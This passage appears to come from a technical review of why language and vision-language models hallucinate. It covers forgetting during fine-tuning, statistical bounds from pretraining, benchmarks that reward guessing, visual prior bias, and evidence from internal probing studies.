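A few researchers have tested whether models can recover facts after fine-tuning on new ones. Dang and colleagues measured how much attention a model pays to a person's name when it answers a question about that person. Adding a few known facts late in training restored this attention and reduced hallucination. The test questions were about people absent from the fine-tuning data, so the added facts probably did not reteach the answers. This supports the view that forgotten knowledge is only out of reach, although late training on known facts could also repair knowledge that the new facts had partly damaged.

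*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that the first steps of training on a new task can disrupt how a model applies its knowledge to an old one. Freezing the model's bottom layers reduced the problem.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They trained a small model on biographies of invented people in two groups, A and B. The groups drew their answers from separate lists, so a hometown in group A never appeared in group B. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from group B's list.

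Recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. Recall then partly recovered, although the training data no longer contained anyone from group A. Later it declined slowly. When the new people's answers came from both lists, recall of both groups declined slowly from the start.

Palit and colleagues explain the collapse with an associative memory in which every fact's key has a common part:

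kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ.

Here μ is the part that all keys share, eᵢ is specific to fact i, and α sets how much the keys share. Early in fine-tuning, the errors on the new facts all push the model towards group B's hometowns. The model's internal representation of every old fact changes at a rate of about −α δ̄, where δ̄ is the average error gradient for the new facts. Since this change is the same for every old fact, it raises the scores of group B's hometowns for everyone. For most people in group A, the correct hometown still scores highest among group A's hometowns, but a hometown from group B now scores higher.

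The recovery depends on normalisation, which keeps each representation in the network at a fixed size. A large common shift therefore leaves less room for information about individuals. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the shift interferes with answers about them too, and training reverses it. When the researchers subtracted the average change from the model's scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

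Palit and colleagues also fine-tuned OLMo 2, a language model with 1 billion parameters, on new facts and tracked its recall of real facts that it could recall before. When the new facts were about invented people, recall of the old facts fell, recovered and then declined slowly. When they were about real products whose makers the model couldn't name beforehand, recall never recovered. Palit and colleagues suggest that a product's type hints at its maker, so the common shift stays useful and training doesn't reverse it.

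For each weight matrix, they then removed the single direction that accounted for most of the change. This restored most of the lost facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also made the model worse at recalling the new facts, but once the model had partly learned them, the edited version recalled more old facts than an unedited version that was equally accurate on the new ones.

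Palit and colleagues measured lost correct answers but not the false answers that replaced them. If their explanation is right, those false answers should be ones that are common among the new facts, because the shift favours them. This might explain why the model that learned ten new facts then answered "Alençon" to thousands of questions, though nobody appears to have tried removing a common shift from that model.

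This result may not carry over to the hallucinations that Kaplan and colleagues studied. For OLMo, Palit and colleagues chose new facts whose answers did not overlap with those of the old facts, which makes a common shift especially harmful. In Kaplan and colleagues' data, old and new facts share many answers, such as countries and languages. Their models also lost old facts gradually while learning new ones, rather than beforehand. Both features match the slow decline, which Palit and colleagues could not undo by removing the shift, so more of those facts may have been erased.

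## What causes hallucination when nothing has been forgotten?

Many hallucinations have causes other than forgetting. A model may never have learned the fact, or it may rely on learned expectations instead of the image. Developers also train and test models in ways that reward guessing. Most of these causes can operate alongside forgetting, and some would make its effects worse.

### Facts that pretraining cannot teach

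Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leads to hallucination even if every statement in the training data is true. Their proof compares writing true statements with sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Half of the statements to be sorted are valid, drawn as in the training data, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can do the sorting by accepting statements to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods, and rejecting the rest.

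Both kinds of sorting mistake lead to false output. If the model accepts 10% of the falsehoods, each of those has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than 10% of what the model writes. If it rejects 10% of the valid statements, a well-calibrated model gives about 10% of its probability to statements below the threshold. Nearly all of those are false, because falsehoods far outnumber valid statements. Adding the two effects gives

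error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up half of the sorting task. Pretraining usually makes δ small, since a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so if someone's birthday is missing from the training data, a model can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. The chance that the next such statement would concern someone new is then about 20%, so we should expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthday questions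 wrong. The errors fall mainly on people who are absent from the data, and we use the number of people who appear once to estimate how many absent people to expect.

The exact bound subtracts some corrections from the 20%. For a perfectly calibrated model and N training examples, it is

error rate ≥ 0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N.

This gives about 18% for 100 million examples but less than 8% for a million. The bound also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as they appear in the training data, so a chatbot that mostly gets questions about celebrities should do better.

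The bound holds for any training method, even one that stores every example perfectly, so it is the clearest case of hallucination without forgetting. Kalai and Vempala's earlier version, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not account for questions or for "I don't know" as a reply. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the earlier bound becomes vacuous when the training data are large compared with the number of unseen statements, without a further assumption about how regular the facts are.

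The statistical argument is compatible with Kaplan and colleagues' account of errors after fine-tuning, because they exclude gaps in pretraining from their count. But it challenges any claim that forgetting causes most internal hallucinations, especially those about obscure facts. For facts that Wikipedia covers, recall failure may be a bigger cause in the leading models, because those models have stored nearly all of them.

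Some errors don't come from missing facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spells out the word and gets the count right.

### Tests that reward guessing

A model that lacks a fact doesn't have to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. In their view, hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. It persists after later training because of how developers grade their models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for "I don't know".

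Suppose two models have each learned the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. One declines to answer the remaining 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 4 of them right and scores 64, although it has given 36 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure. The first model would still score 60, but the second would score 64 − 324 = −260. The argument for this change relies on calculations like these and on the survey of benchmarks, so it is uncertain how much adopting it would reduce hallucination.

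The proposal that forgetting causes hallucination also assumes this tendency to guess, since a model that had lost a fact could otherwise decline to answer.

### An argument from computability

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli prove that no computable model can answer every possible set of questions correctly. They use a diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor used to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all the models and all the questions, then choose a correct answer to each question that differs from the answer given by the model with the same number. The table shows the first three models and questions.

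| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Model 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model 3 | No | No | No |
| Correct answer | No | No | Yes |

Model 1 is wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2, and so on down the list. The list includes every model at every stage of its training, so more training data doesn't help. If the questions allow more than two answers, we can also choose each correct answer to contradict all the models up to that point in the list, which makes each model wrong about infinitely many questions.

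This proof explains little about the hallucinations people meet in practice. Its "correct answers" are chosen so that the models fail, and it doesn't imply that a model must get Marie Curie's birthplace wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain errors on problems a model can compute, that a model which never answers never hallucinates, and that the theorem doesn't apply to a model that can look things up in an outside source. The proof is compatible with any view about forgetting, since it applies whether or not a model forgets.

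The paper does identify some real tasks where errors are unavoidable. For instance, even if it has forgotten nothing, a model whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of its input can't list all strings of n characters from a two-letter alphabet, because there are 2ⁿ of them.

### Fine-tuning that teaches a model to guess

Fine-tuning a model on answers it doesn't know may teach it to answer regardless of what it knows. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested this with LLaMA models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Each model answered a set of trivia questions, and the researchers replaced its wrong answers with "I don't know". The larger model knew more, so its dataset contained answers that the smaller model did not know. The researchers fine-tuned the smaller model on each dataset separately and tested it on 17,524 new questions.

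| Source of the training answers | Epochs | Wrong | Correct | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 1 | 675 | 7,205 | 9,644 |
| Smaller model | 5 | 426 | 6,614 | 10,484 |
| Larger model | 1 | 1,168 | 8,390 | 7,966 |
| Larger model | 5 | 1,134 | 7,475 | 8,915 |

Training on the larger model's answers led to 125% more wrong answers, averaged over five epochs. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because the same training also led to more correct answers.

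However, the larger model's dataset also contained fewer examples of "I don't know", as Wee and Baghdadi note. After five epochs, the model trained on it attempted 1,569 more questions than the other version, getting 861 more right and 708 more wrong. That is roughly what we would expect if it had only become more willing to try questions it half knew. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can change how readily a model guesses, but to show that unfamiliar answers teach it to guess, the researchers would need two datasets with the same number of "I don't know" examples.

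Imitation is probably not the main reason models lose facts they used to give correctly, since training on a million facts about random codes did little damage to that earlier knowledge. Imitation could still be a major cause of false answers to questions the model could never answer, because the experiment did not count those answers.

### When expectations override the picture

Vision-language models often report what a picture would normally show instead of what it does show. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on altered pictures of familiar things, such as a bird with a third leg or an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. All five models identified the subjects of the original pictures and counted their parts correctly. On the altered pictures, they counted correctly 17% of the time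 on average, and 76% of their answers matched the normal number. For birds with an extra leg, accuracy was 1%.

These errors depend on knowledge the models have kept. A model that had forgotten that birds have two legs would be less likely to answer "two". Accuracy fell by another 2 to 6 points when the researchers wrote the subject's name on the altered picture, and rose by 21 points when they masked the background.

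In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly such expectations influence LLaVA-1.5 by running it with and without the image on questions from POPE, the yes-or-no test for invented objects. The divergence between the two sets of output probabilities averaged 1.20 when the model answered correctly and 0.46 when it hallucinated, so the image had less effect on the wrong answers.

They then corrected for the expectation by changing each token's score to

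2 × (score with the image) − (score without the image).

In one example, LLaVA-1.5 is shown a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs and answers "seven", as it does without the picture. Suppose "seven" scores 5.0 with the picture and 5.2 without it, while "six" scores 4.6 with it and 3.0 without. The corrected scores are 4.8 for "seven" and 6.2 for "six", so the model now answers correctly. This method and a variant that adjusts the strength of the correction improved POPE accuracy by up to 6.5 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 7.2 for Qwen-VL. Neither changes the model's weights, so the information needed for the better answers must already have been in the model.

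### Does the model fail to see, or fail to use what it sees?

Researchers disagree about which part of a vision-language model causes hallucination. Ren and colleagues blame the language model, partly because LLaVA's image encoder, tested alone, was right in 83% of the cases where the whole model was wrong. But their reported precision of 83.7% and recall of 98.3% imply that the object was present in about 82% of those cases, so always answering "yes" would have been almost as accurate. These figures also imply that the encoder wrongly reported about 85% of the absent objects as present. The encoder could apparently detect objects that LLaVA had missed, but it rejected few of the ones LLaVA had invented.

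*A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes object hallucination to the encoder and the connector. When LLaVA's language model received a written list of the objects in each picture instead of the picture, it answered at least 99% of POPE questions correctly. This shows that the language model can use clear information, but a written list leaves little room for the model's priors to affect its answers. An ambiguous image might leave much more.

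The same study found that the encoder alone scored 83.3% in POPE's random setting, while the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA scored 91.3%, so further training had evidently improved on the encoder. In the adversarial setting, where the absent objects are ones that often appear with something in the picture, the encoder scored 86.0% and LLaVA 84.3%. The two tests were not identical, but we would expect a language model's learned associations between objects to cause the most errors in the adversarial setting.

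A weak image encoder doesn't always determine how well the whole model performs. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* that language models could largely make up for image features that carried less information about their context.

#### Information that does not reach the answer

Several studies have found correct information inside a model that gives a wrong answer. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used 197 pairs of normal and altered pictures like those of Vo and colleagues. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL counted correctly in 138 of the normal pictures but only 6 of the altered ones. The researchers trained classifiers to read the count from the model's internal activations. In half of the cases where the model gave the expected number instead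 of the true one, a classifier applied to a middle layer had assigned the true number a probability above 50%. For the 7-billion-parameter version, this happened in 62% of such cases.

They also copied the model's internal state for an altered picture into its processing of the normal one. Copying early states had almost no effect on the answer, whereas copying late ones moved it towards the altered count. The true number was therefore often present in the middle of the network but had little influence on the output. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise traced invented objects to internal components, which formed two pathways in all five models it examined.

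In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues attribute object hallucination to the network's last layer, which turns the final activations into token probabilities. They covered one object with a black patch in each of 500 pictures from a common training dataset. LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters gave the correct answer, that the hidden object was absent, in only 49% of cases. Classifiers trained on the internal activations detected whether an object was present with about 95% accuracy, compared with 81% for the model's own answers.

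Neither study proves that the output stage is the only weak point, because a classifier trained for a single question can pick up signals too faint for the model to use. Li and colleagues provide stronger evidence with a remedy that reduced hallucination by making a model unlearn something. They updated only the output layer, training it to make phrases about invented objects less probable. LLaVA's accuracy on pictures with a hidden object rose from 49% to 84%, and the share of its captions with an invented object fell from 47% to 35%.

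Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of the picture that each question was about. Across six models and three benchmarks, this barely changed the output probabilities for 40–97% of the questions. On 83 such questions, classifiers applied to the image encoders could tell blurred from clear pictures 72–79% of the time, but the models' answers changed in only 2–11% of cases. Zhang chose these 83 questions because blurring had little effect on one of the six models, which explains part of the contrast. Detecting a blur is also easier than reading the original detail. Ignoring a detail is sometimes harmless, and on one benchmark Qwen3-VL made fewer mistakes on the questions where blurring had the least effect.

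The disagreement may arise partly because studies examine different errors. *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared models of different designs. Better-trained language models reduced errors about objects that often appear together, while stronger image encoders and higher resolution reduced confusion between things that look alike.

### Reinforcement learning with the wrong pictures

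Training may also fail to correct a model that hallucinates image content, because reinforcement learning for visual reasoning usually rewards a correct final answer, however the model reached it. In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL on geometry problems after replacing the diagrams with blank or randomly chosen images. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on four mathematics benchmarks, tested with the correct images.

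| Images in training | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.72 | 50.89 |
| Correct | 44.74 | 53.52 |
| Blank | 42.25 | 53.15 |
| Random | 42.45 | 54.23 |

The smaller model learned most from the correct diagrams, but the larger one did slightly better with random images. Evidently, much of what the models learned was general reasoning that did not require seeing the problem. A model could describe a diagram that wasn't there and still earn the reward by reaching the right answer.

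The study measures accuracy and doesn't count invented descriptions, so it doesn't show that this training increases hallucination. The researchers conclude that the training makes models rely more on text, but their results give little support for this. Replacing the test images with blank ones lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 21.7 points before training and 22.8 points after normal training, so the model depended on images at least as much as before. In earlier tests with POPE, this kind of reinforcement learning also often left hallucination unchanged or reduced it.

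### Each can occur without the other

Pretrained models hallucinate before anyone fine-tunes them. Some of these errors may still come from forgetting, because pretraining is a long sequence of updates during which a model may lose facts it learned early on. But forgetting can't explain why a model gives wrong birthdays for people who never appeared in its training data.

Models can also forget without hallucinating. The clearest cases involve a lost format. LLaVA, for example, scored 3% on multiple-choice science questions because it no longer answered in the required form. Evidence that refusals replace lost facts is weaker. When Wee and Baghdadi trained the smaller LLaMA model on its own answers, it gave 591 fewer correct answers and 249 fewer wrong ones after five epochs than after one, and said "I don't know" 840 more times. The model may have lost some of those facts or only become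 more cautious about giving them.

So forgetting is neither necessary nor sufficient for hallucination. The two could still be related, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though some smokers never get it and some people who have never smoked do. But a model's hallucination rate can't be treated as a measure of how much it has forgotten.

### How forgetting can add to the other causes

The effects of forgetting and guessing multiply. Suppose a model lacks the answers to 30 out of 100 questions and guesses on half of those, giving 15 answers that are nearly all wrong. Fine-tuning then makes it forget 10 more answers and guess 90% of the time when it lacks an answer, so it now makes 36 guesses. Preventing only the forgetting would leave 27 guesses, and preventing only the extra guessing would leave 20. To separate the two effects, researchers need to count refusals as well as wrong answers.

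Both explanations also predict more errors about rare facts. According to the statistical argument, this is because pretraining data often omit them. Interference would have the same effect because a model loses weakly held facts more easily. A high error rate on obscure questions therefore doesn't by itself favor one explanation over the other.

In vision-language models, training on images could weaken the skills that keep a model from relying too much on its expectations. Jing and colleagues gave written descriptions of pictures to Vicuna, the 7-billion-parameter language model inside LLaVA, before and after its training with images. Its accuracy rose from 93% to 100% on whether objects were present, but fell from 80% to 63% on how objects related to one another. This fall could be forgetting that leads to external hallucination. Comparing outputs with and without the image, as Ren and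 colleagues did, could test this more directly. If fine-tuning makes a model forget how to use images, the difference between the two outputs should shrink as its hallucinations increase.

Methods that prevent forgetting could also make this kind of hallucination harder to fix. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Qwen model on altered pictures, which raised its accuracy on a set of them from 12% to 65%. The training works by weakening the model's bias toward answering that an ostrich has two legs. A penalty that kept the model's answers on the same pictures close to its old ones would preserve both the bias and the hallucination.
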